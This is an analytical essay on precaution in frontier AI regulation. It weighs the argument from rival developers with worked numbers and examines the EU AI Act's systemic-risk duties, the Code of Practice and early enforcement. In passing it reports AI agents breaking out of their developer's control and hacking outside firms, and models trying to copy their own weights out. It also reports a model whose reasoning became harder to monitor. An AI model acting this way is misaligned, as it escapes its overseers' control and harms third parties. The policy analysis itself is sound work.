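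This argument suits harms from which people can recover. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because insurance pays out afterwards and, as Anthropic warned its investors, might not cover the loss. The objection is also weaker for dangers that developers have already identified, because they can test whether a model is able to break into a computer network even if they cannot foresee all its uses.

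Some opponents distrust the regulator as well as the rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects that an AI agency with the powers of the US Food and Drug Administration would punish companies out of political favour. This worry is serious for products that generate speech, and it applies to any official with discretion to block a release. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, also opposes drug-style approval, even after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the administration.

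### The less careful rival

In Washington, the most influential argument for moving fast is that unilateral caution would give rivals the advantage. The Action Plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* recalls that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme.

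The worked example can include a rival. Testing first was worth 40 and releasing at once was worth −150. Suppose the time spent testing gives a rival a chance *q* of releasing the same kind of model untested, and releasing at once would have prevented this. The rival's untested model brings the same expected loss as one's own, 250, so testing first is now worth 40 − 250*q*.

| Chance that the rival releases (*q*) | Value of testing first | Value of releasing at once |
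|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −150 |
| 0.16 | 0 | −150 |
| 0.50 | −85 | −150 |
| 0.76 | −150 | −150 |
| 1 | −210 | −150 |

Testing has negative value once the chance of being overtaken, *q*, passes the fairly low threshold of 0.16. Even then, immediate release is better than testing only when *q* passes 0.76. Never releasing does not avoid the risk of being overtaken, because a rival can take advantage of a ban too.

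Even above 0.76, speed does not make anyone safer in this example. If the rival is certain to release, the expected loss is 250 whichever developer goes first. Rushing only earns the developer the gain of 100 and saves it the cost of the test. Speed would reduce the harm only if the rival's model were more dangerous than the developer's own untested one.

Two more numbers make the assumptions explicit. Let *k* be the danger of the rival's model relative to one's own, so that its expected loss is 250*k*. Let *f* be the chance that going first stops the rival. Rushing is better than testing only if *q* × *k* × *f* is greater than 0.76.

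- The rival must be close behind, or *q* will be low. A competitor who is a year behind is unlikely to overtake during a one-month test.
- The rival's model must be dangerous. If it is only half as dangerous as one's own, no value of *q* justifies rushing. If it is twice as dangerous, perhaps because the rival has no safeguards, and going first is sure to stop it, the threshold for *q* falls to 0.38.
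- Going first must prevent the rival's harm. If it does so only half the time and the two models are equally dangerous, rushing is never the better choice.

The third assumption seems the weakest. AI companies routinely release models after a competitor has released something similar, and a government that wants its own model for military reasons has even less reason to stop. A dominant company might deprive its rivals of customers and money, or set standards that they have to follow, but either would take longer to limit harm from rivals' models than preparing for that harm would.

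### Getting the best models to defenders first

A model that finds a flaw in software can help an attacker exploit it or help the owner repair it, so it matters who has the model first. The Action Plan predicts that AI will strengthen both sides but calls AI systems "excellent defensive tools", especially for operators of critical infrastructure with little money. Because the United States leads in AI, the administration also treats the dangers of American models as a sign of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

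The same reasoning appears in the purpose section of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The president attributes the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. He accepts that advanced AI creates new national security concerns, and plans to work with companies so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against threats. The order is meant to help defenders including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

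This is the strongest argument for speed, because it explains how going first could reduce the damage from a rival's model without stopping its release. But it supports early access for defenders, not early release to everyone. A developer can give a model to selected defenders while testing continues. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* recounts that Anthropic kept Mythos from the public after internal tests showed what it could do to computer systems.

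The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Software owners can often fix a flaw within days, though a small hospital may take far longer to install the fix. A vaccine against an engineered pathogen would take months at best. If the danger is that the model itself escapes control, giving copies to defenders could add to the risk.

### How far the argument from rivals goes

Critics reply that the argument from rivals can justify any speed, because however little testing a developer does, someone can always imagine a competitor who does less. People who take the argument that far consider one danger and ignore the others, which is the fault Sunstein found in strong precaution.

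Supporters can answer that they don't favour unlimited speed. The Action Plan calls for federal evaluation of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, in partnership with developers, and states that experts poorly understand the inner workings of these systems. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) likewise recommends technical collaboration over compulsory approval. These positions show that supporters value information about danger, but they don't establish what should happen when a developer receives alarming results and wants to release anyway.

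A second reply is that each side rushes because the other does. In the example *q* was fixed, but a real rival also sets its pace by watching its competitors. This returns developers to the prisoner's dilemma, where all of them may skip testing. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to break this cycle by slowing research and delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

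People who think moving fast is safer reply that restraint by one side does not guarantee restraint by the other. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this point, but it does not show that matching the Soviet Union would have been safer. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it is hard to see how making more of them would have protected Americans. The argument is also much weaker within a country than between countries, because a rule that binds two rival American companies can slow both at once.

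Finally, a developer can use a lead to make time for testing. The White House insists that the United States is ahead, and the Action Plan would lengthen the lead by tightening export controls on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The longer the lead, the lower *q* is during a test. Bostrom's case for a brief pause after reaching the capability also supports using the lead this way.

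Supporters of speed can respond that leads are fragile, since spies may steal a model and officials may let a short review drag on. These risks are a good reason to protect models from theft and to set deadlines for reviewers. They are also a much better argument against long approval procedures than against short tests. A 30-day test fits easily into a six-month lead, but a process as slow as developing and approving a new drug, which usually takes years, would use up the whole lead.

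## The view that rules in proportion to the evidence are precaution enough

A 30-day test and a ten-year approval process are both precautions, and many rules are less burdensome than either. People who take the middle position therefore see no need to choose between making developers prove safety and letting them go as fast as they can. They point out that legal precautions must be proportionate, as the European Commission's 2000 guidance requires. In their view, governments should make developers test their models, disclose the results and report serious incidents while evidence of danger is thin, then tighten those duties as the evidence grows or loosen them if the danger proves small.

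Europeans who hold this view tend to defend a law whose requirements already increase with risk, while Americans who hold it tend to want better evidence first and binding limits later, if at all.

### The European version

The AI Act's preamble calls for "a clearly defined risk-based approach". In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) sums this up as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". The Act sorts AI systems into four levels. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets safety requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules, and most others have no new duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

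Supporters regard this as precaution balanced against innovation. The duties apply before anyone is harmed, but the maker of a spam filter does not have to take precautions against an engineered pathogen. The rules can also tighten without a new law. The Commission can change the compute threshold, and the Act calls for developers of the most capable models to keep up with the state of the art in testing, so a developer still using 2025's methods in 2028 might be breaking the law.

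Safety engineers similarly keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This standard is less strict than requiring proof of safety, because it allows some risk to remain, but a developer still may not ignore a danger merely because nobody has measured it.

### The American version

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls its approach "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their models and safety practices. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers would have legal protection, and a reporting system would collect reports of accidents after release. The study takes no position on particular bills.

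Bommasani and colleagues draw partly on the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on smoking, and oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally. The researchers conclude that outsiders need to be able to check what an industry knows about its own products, though they do not accuse AI developers of similar motives.

It also defines evidence broadly, counting simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other technologies as well as injuries. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm, for example, without watching one explode. Bommasani and colleagues share Dean Ball's worry about path dependency but draw a different conclusion from it. They observe that early technical decisions about the internet persisted even as new risks emerged, so they want safety considered early. Developers will make early choices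 about AI even if legislators make none.

None of this means that binding limits must wait. The view that they must is stated most clearly in a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept part of this. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register a model, assess its risks and document the results. Thin evidence can justify postponing a limit on what developers may do, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to document, because the documents would provide the missing evidence.

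Developers are unlikely to produce enough evidence voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email may later persuade a jury. A legal duty to document dangers would prevent companies from choosing to leave them unrecorded. Some developers fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. It may, but that would be because legislators found the facts persuasive, and supporters of evidence-based policy would find it hard to object to that.

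The same concern for independent evidence motivates a proposal to improve Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard for which models need federal review, and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would also publish its criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that receive early access to models. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal would make mistakes easier to catch, but developers could still decline to take part because the framework is voluntary.

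### Preparing society for capable models

Rules for developers protect people only from the developers who obey them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, and say the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover from it. For example, being able to restore records from backups makes a hospital more resilient, whichever model an attacker uses.

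They also want to reform institutions. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas some enthusiasts assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and some critics treat the obstacles as permanent. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress does.

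Resilience partly counters the argument from rivals. In the worked example, suppose better defences halve the loss from a dangerous model, from 5,000 to 2,500. A rival's untested release then brings an expected loss of 125 instead of 250. Testing first is worth 40 − 125*q*, where *q* is the chance of being overtaken. This stays positive until *q* reaches 0.32, twice the earlier threshold of 0.16. Releasing untested is still a losing choice, at −25. Resilience therefore lowers the risk of testing first, without any agreement with the rival.

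But if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to build defences, and a criminal with a new model does not have to wait for them. A government that wants resilience therefore has to start paying for it before the evidence is conclusive, which is itself a precaution. This precaution is fairly safe, because backups and prompt software repairs are useful even if the feared attack never comes. However, they offer much less protection against an engineered pathogen, and perhaps none against an AI system that nobody can stop.

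### Whether "systemic risk" is too vague

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks the AI Act's key category, systemic risk, makes uncertainty permanent. A model can qualify as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This benchmark moves with the technology, and neither it nor the compute threshold specifies which harms the law is supposed to prevent.

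The Act leaves much of the work of filling the gap to the Code of Practice, which developers helped to draft. Carey expects developers to favour risks that they can measure. The Code's third draft listed risks to fundamental rights for "potential consideration", separately from the risks that every signatory had to assess. Carey also finds a gap between models and the products built on them. A company can put a model with systemic risk into a product that the Act treats as minimal risk, and few duties then apply to the product itself, although that is what people use.

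Carey still considers regulation essential, and the obvious remedy, a precise definition, has drawbacks too. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the Act's categories are too rigid and give officials a false sense of certainty about a changing technology. One of Carey's examples supports Khutsishvili. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to keep catching the largest fish, which left a poorer breeding stock, and a vaguer rule would have been easier to correct.

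*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely, and replacing them with specific rules as knowledge improves. The final Code of Practice has moved in this direction by naming four risks that signatories must always assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

However, Schuett and colleagues attach two conditions: regulators and third parties must closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and governments must urgently build expertise. Without that supervision, developers decide for themselves what a broad principle means, which is Carey's objection. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, which is small for the job. Whether the uncertainty is permanent therefore depends more on officials having enough staff to reduce it case by case than on the Act's wording.

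### Whether the rules follow risk at all

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are not risk-based. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A developer can't estimate either for a model with countless uses, and "systemic risk" refers to effects on the whole market or society rather than the likelihood of a particular harm. Ebers would prefer to regulate applications instead of the technology behind them.

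Ebers objects most clearly to the compute threshold, because a model's danger also depends on how people use it and how well the developer trained it, and some smaller models outperform larger ones. He adds that France and Germany successfully lobbied for a threshold that would spare their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

More broadly, Ebers objects that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks, whereas EU law on medical devices accepts some risks if the benefits are greater. He also objects that the Act rests on little data. The Commission conceded in its 2021 impact assessment that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers thinks officials can fix much of this through guidelines and later amendments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, supported his research, which is a reason to check the argument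 carefully but not to dismiss it.

The criticism is stronger against the label "risk-based" than against the rules. Ebers himself distinguishes risks, which have known probabilities, from uncertainties, which do not. The precautionary principle is meant for uncertainties, so a law that applied only once probabilities were known would not be precautionary.

The threshold is also easier to defend as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of its danger. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, a burden that Casper and colleagues consider negligible for disclosure duties, and can ask the Commission for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model is worse, but the Commission can designate one below the threshold. These replies do not address the charge about lobbying. A threshold set to spare particular companies is hard to reconcile with the Commission's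 condition that precautions must not discriminate.

### When the first clear evidence is a catastrophe

A more serious objection, from critics who want stronger precautions, is that a policy that waits for unmistakable signs of danger will act too late if the first such sign is a disaster. Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, to show how a good record can lead engineers to neglect warnings.

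The worked example assumes even odds that a model is dangerous and a 10% chance that releasing a dangerous one causes disaster. Under these assumptions, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If a developer releases nine untested models, all of the same unknown kind, and nothing goes wrong, the probability that they are dangerous falls only from 50% to about 28%. This is because dangerous models would produce the same result with a probability of 0.9^9, or about 39%, and 0.39 ÷ (1 + 0.39) is about 0.28. A tenth untested release is still worth about −40, and a good test would have given the developer far more evidence than the nine releases did.

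Defenders of evidence-led rules can reply that they never proposed to wait for a disaster. The 2025 warnings about biological weapons give this reply some support, because the warnings came from developers' tests rather than an attack. Bommasani and colleagues report that in April 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Kapoor and colleagues are looking for early signs of another danger, AI that automates AI research, by giving agents long, open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

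The reply works only if somebody has to act on the warning. In 2025 the developers decided for themselves what their results required. The 2024 article by Bommasani and others set out four milestones for research and policy, including a list of risks and a plan for responding to them. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and say that existing reports arguably meet them already. Without an agreed standard, an industry can keep asking for more studies, as tobacco companies did for decades.

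A government could solve much of this problem by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a restriction. For example, it might decide that if an independent test finds that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer may not release it until its safeguards pass a second test. Such a rule would be proportionate, because it would restrict release only if the evidence appeared. It would also be a binding limit, but supporters of evidence-led policy have been much more specific about how to collect evidence than about what should follow from it.

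### The points in dispute

Part of the disagreement between the three views is about values, such as how much delay in finding new medicines is acceptable to avoid a small chance of disaster. But each view also relies on claims about existing rules and how they came about, which are easier to check:

- **What must a developer do before release?** If the law requires serious tests and safeguards, the charge that governments are doing nothing is wrong. If it mostly requires a published plan, developers still judge their own evidence.
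- **Can a government stop a dangerous model?** Proportionate rules need someone with the authority to act when the evidence turns bad. Supporters of speed fear that officials would misuse such a power, so its limits matter too.
- **Do the rules cover models that developers use internally?** If they begin at release, they miss the stage at which agents broke out in 2026.
- **Has competition weakened the safeguards?** Rules that follow the evidence should have become stricter as signs of danger accumulated. If governments relaxed them instead, something other than evidence was setting the pace.
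- **Why have stronger measures not become law?** Legislators may have judged them disproportionate or unworkable, or they may have given way to lobbying and fear of foreign rivals. Only the first explanation fits the claim that the present rules are precaution enough.

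## What European law requires before a powerful model is released

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must look for serious risks in its most capable general-purpose models before releasing them, reduce the risks it finds and report to the European Commission. The voluntary Code of Practice explains in much more detail how to meet these duties. A company doesn't need an official's permission to train or release a model in the European Union, however capable the model is.

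Most of the Act deals with uses of AI. Besides social scoring, it bans practices such as building facial recognition databases from photographs scraped indiscriminately off the internet. Makers of high-risk systems must show that a product meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, though the EU has postponed those rules. The Act does not ban any level of capability. A model is legal even if it could break into a bank or help someone design a pathogen, although using it for either purpose would be a crime under other laws.

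The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require every developer to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The duties concerning catastrophe apply only to models with systemic risk.

### Which models have systemic risk

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Having high impact capabilities means roughly that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Benchmarks can help establish a model's capabilities, and a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high impact capabilities.

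A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

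Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would use 6.3 × 10^24 operations and stay below it. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

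The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. A model with a trillion parameters that used 40 billion at a time would need just 3.6 × 10^24 operations for the same text, about a third of the threshold. The formula leaves out later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. These stages can add a great deal of computation, which counts toward the threshold because the threshold applies to the cumulative total.

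The threshold may also catch models that are nowhere near the frontier. This worried the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that chapter, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text. If the threshold is too low, a small group of officials has to read reports on models that hardly matter.

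Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition, or after the developer knows that it will. Developers can do the calculation in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends.

The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the developer cannot prove its case, the Commission must reject it. This does reverse the burden of proof, but only on whether the extra duties apply, and a developer that loses can still release the model.

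The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. After six months, the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider, giving new reasons.

### What the Act itself demands

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
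- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The article is short and does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, how long testing should last or whether anyone outside the company must take part. It also does not expressly forbid releasing a model that does badly in its tests. A lawyer could argue that a developer who releases such a model has failed to mitigate the risk, but only the Code makes this a clear rule. Lawyers disagree about how the Act's exemption for research affects models that stay inside a company, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns developers not to assume that such models are out of scope.

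### From named risks to a decision

The Code's Safety and Security chapter took nine months and several drafts, with comments from developers and civil society. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) begin *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* with ten principles, including the precautionary principle, which they consider particularly important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. At that point, they conclude from it only that developers should take into account where the technology is heading, as well as what it can do now, when they identify risks.

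Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding flaws in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

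Signatories must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk they find, they write scenarios of how it might come about.

The signatory then needs a safety framework, a document that explains how it tests for these risks and what it will do at each level of danger. The framework must include the company's forecast of when its models will reach the next level. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. Officials therefore have at least about a week to read a new framework before the model comes out, but they do not have to approve it.

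The levels of danger, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier at giving a novice substantial help in copying a known pathogen, and a higher tier at helping an expert design a new pathogen. Setting tiers in advance makes it harder for a company with a launch date to play down a bad result. The company can still revise its framework, but it must record what it changed and why.

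The next step is testing, where the Code is much more exacting than the Act. Testers should try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and should minimise the chance that the model hides them. They should also have enough time, which the Code considers to be at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This is close to the 30-day test that fits easily into a six-month lead over a rival. Developers must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. Ebers doubts that anyone can do this for a general-purpose model, and the Code partly allows for this difficulty by accepting a verbal score such as "moderate".

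Finally, the signatory compares the results with its tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, users get around the safeguards or the model improves after the assessment. It may keep developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

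A separate commitment covers theft. Signatories must protect an unreleased model against outside criminals and against insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its own files out. The Code describes the criminals as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service would have far greater resources. Companies must plan for other attackers they expect, but the Code gives no comparable standard for defending against states.

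### What officials and outsiders get to see

Before releasing a model, the signatory writes a report on it for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge for themselves what the scores mean. Finally, it covers how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months.

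The developer must submit this report by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith may submit it up to 15 business days later if it promptly sends an interim version explaining why it is going ahead with the release. The AI Office may therefore receive the full test results three weeks after the public receives the model. Officials can still act on the results if the model runs on the company's own servers, but an open-weight model may by then have been copied to thousands of computers.

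Independent outsiders must also test the model, with access to versions that have the fewest safeguards. There are two exceptions:

- **No qualified evaluator is available.** The developer has to make an early search, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
- **The model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model".** It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must have no other reason to think the risk is greater. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, if the developer knows it well enough and has no grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

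The reference-model exception is sensible for small models, but a company at the frontier can rarely use it because its newest model usually outscores all earlier models. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator matters more, because few organisations can test whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons, and the Code does not create any new ones.

After release, signatories must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

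| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are strict, but they start only once the company notices the incident. When OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026, the company reportedly took days to find out, and a five-day deadline would not have started until then.

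### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Commission's current list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

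Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a company from the Act. Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk on the EU market, and a developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Signing mainly makes compliance easier. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they can discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs.

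It is less clear how much legal protection a developer gets by signing the Code. The law article *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code creates a presumption that the developer meets the Act's requirements. Article 55 mentions such a presumption only for European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, and lets developers "rely on" a code until such a standard exists. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that followed the Code carefully would be in a strong position, but the Commission could still find against it.

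The Code's rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk is clearest for companies that agreed to it. If Meta, which did not, released a model after alarming tests, the Commission would have to argue that Meta had breached the general duty to mitigate risk in Article 55. It might well succeed, but its case would depend on how that article is interpreted.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, as the technology law society SCL notes in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The extra time covers OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the Code's drafters gave as examples of the most advanced models. The delay mattered more in 2025, before newer models overtook both, but it still matters for older open-weight models, which people can go on using and modifying for years.

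### Timing and the burden of proof

The European rules do well on timing. The developer has to assess the model before release, run lighter tests during development and monitor the model after release. If the developer finds a danger, it can act before anyone is hurt. The AI Office gets involved later, because a company can release a model on the day it submits its report, or even earlier.

The burden of proof is harder to judge. The Code goes beyond the mildest version of precaution because it makes the company gather the evidence and write the justification, and the safety margin means that doubt should count against release. On paper, this is close to the burden-shifting version. But the AI developer decides whether its own evidence meets a standard that it wrote, whereas a drug company has to convince a regulator.

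That matters because a developer would not bear the whole cost of a disaster. In the worked example, release brings a gain of 100 and a disaster costs 5,000, so release is worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster is below 2%. Suppose the developer keeps the entire gain but would pay only 500 of the damage before going bankrupt. Release is then profitable for the developer at any chance below 20%. The dangerous model carried a 10% chance of disaster, so releasing it would, on average, cost society 400 and earn the developer 50.

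A real company may choose a stricter threshold out of conscience or fear for its reputation. It must also defend that choice in writing to the AI Office, which can dispute it and, since August 2026, has been able to restrict a model or fine its developer. These are good reasons to expect companies to act on more than pure self-interest, but a company does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

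People who favour proportionate rules can defend this arrangement because nobody yet knows where the right threshold lies, and a number that officials fixed in 2025 might already be wrong. Officials can learn by letting companies propose thresholds and comparing them, but only if they challenge the weak ones. The drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people for such work, but it had 36 when enforcement began.

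### Compliance so far

For the first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine developers under these rules (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms, and that it might open investigations before the end of the month.

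Without an official verdict, most of the evidence comes from what developers publish, and it supports two quite different readings.

On a favourable reading, the main Western developers, apart from Meta, are doing broadly what they promised. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter in 2025 as the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, so companies that signed it knew what they were agreeing to. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Developers also publish unfavourable findings about their own models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that describes the model and its tests, OpenAI disclosed that monitoring the model's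 reasoning had become harder and less reliable.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) bases the critical reading partly on the same document. OpenAI released Astra despite the weaker monitoring. The company treated the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend, as the main safeguard, and stated that it would not accept any further weakening of monitoring. Another company might have decided that monitoring was already too weak. The Code requires developers to justify their criteria but does not define an adequate justification, so OpenAI could follow the procedure and still be wrong about the risk.

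Some of these choices lean towards caution. When Astra refused a request during a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a successful completion of the task, assuming the model could have done it. This risks a false alarm to avoid missing a danger. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible, but objects that the system card does not distinguish it from a technical necessity. A reader would not realise that another company could have scored the same test the other way.

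Developers also have considerable freedom to choose who tests their models. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The refusal does not prove a breach of the Code, which requires qualified independent evaluators but does not name the British institute.

The existence of safety frameworks is weaker evidence of the Code's effect than it appears. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared developers' frameworks with the Code's requirements. Anthropic's framework dated from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April, before the Code was final. Meta also had one, although it refused to sign the Code. Companies evidently had other reasons to write them. The Code may have made later versions more thorough, but the existence of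 a framework doesn't show that.

Some of the Code's requirements are still being clarified. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interpret the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, with a detailed checklist for developers. Broad principles should be turned into specific rules in this way, but the analysis came 15 months after the Code, and developers had to interpret the commitment themselves in the meantime.

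The evidence is good enough to conclude that leading developers run tests and write reports of the kind the Code describes, but it is much weaker on whether the Code has ever changed a decision to release a model. The most obvious possible example is Anthropic's decision not to release its original Mythos model to the public after seeing its hacking abilities. The Code is meant to produce this outcome, but Anthropic already had its own policy for dangerous models and might have done the same without European rules.

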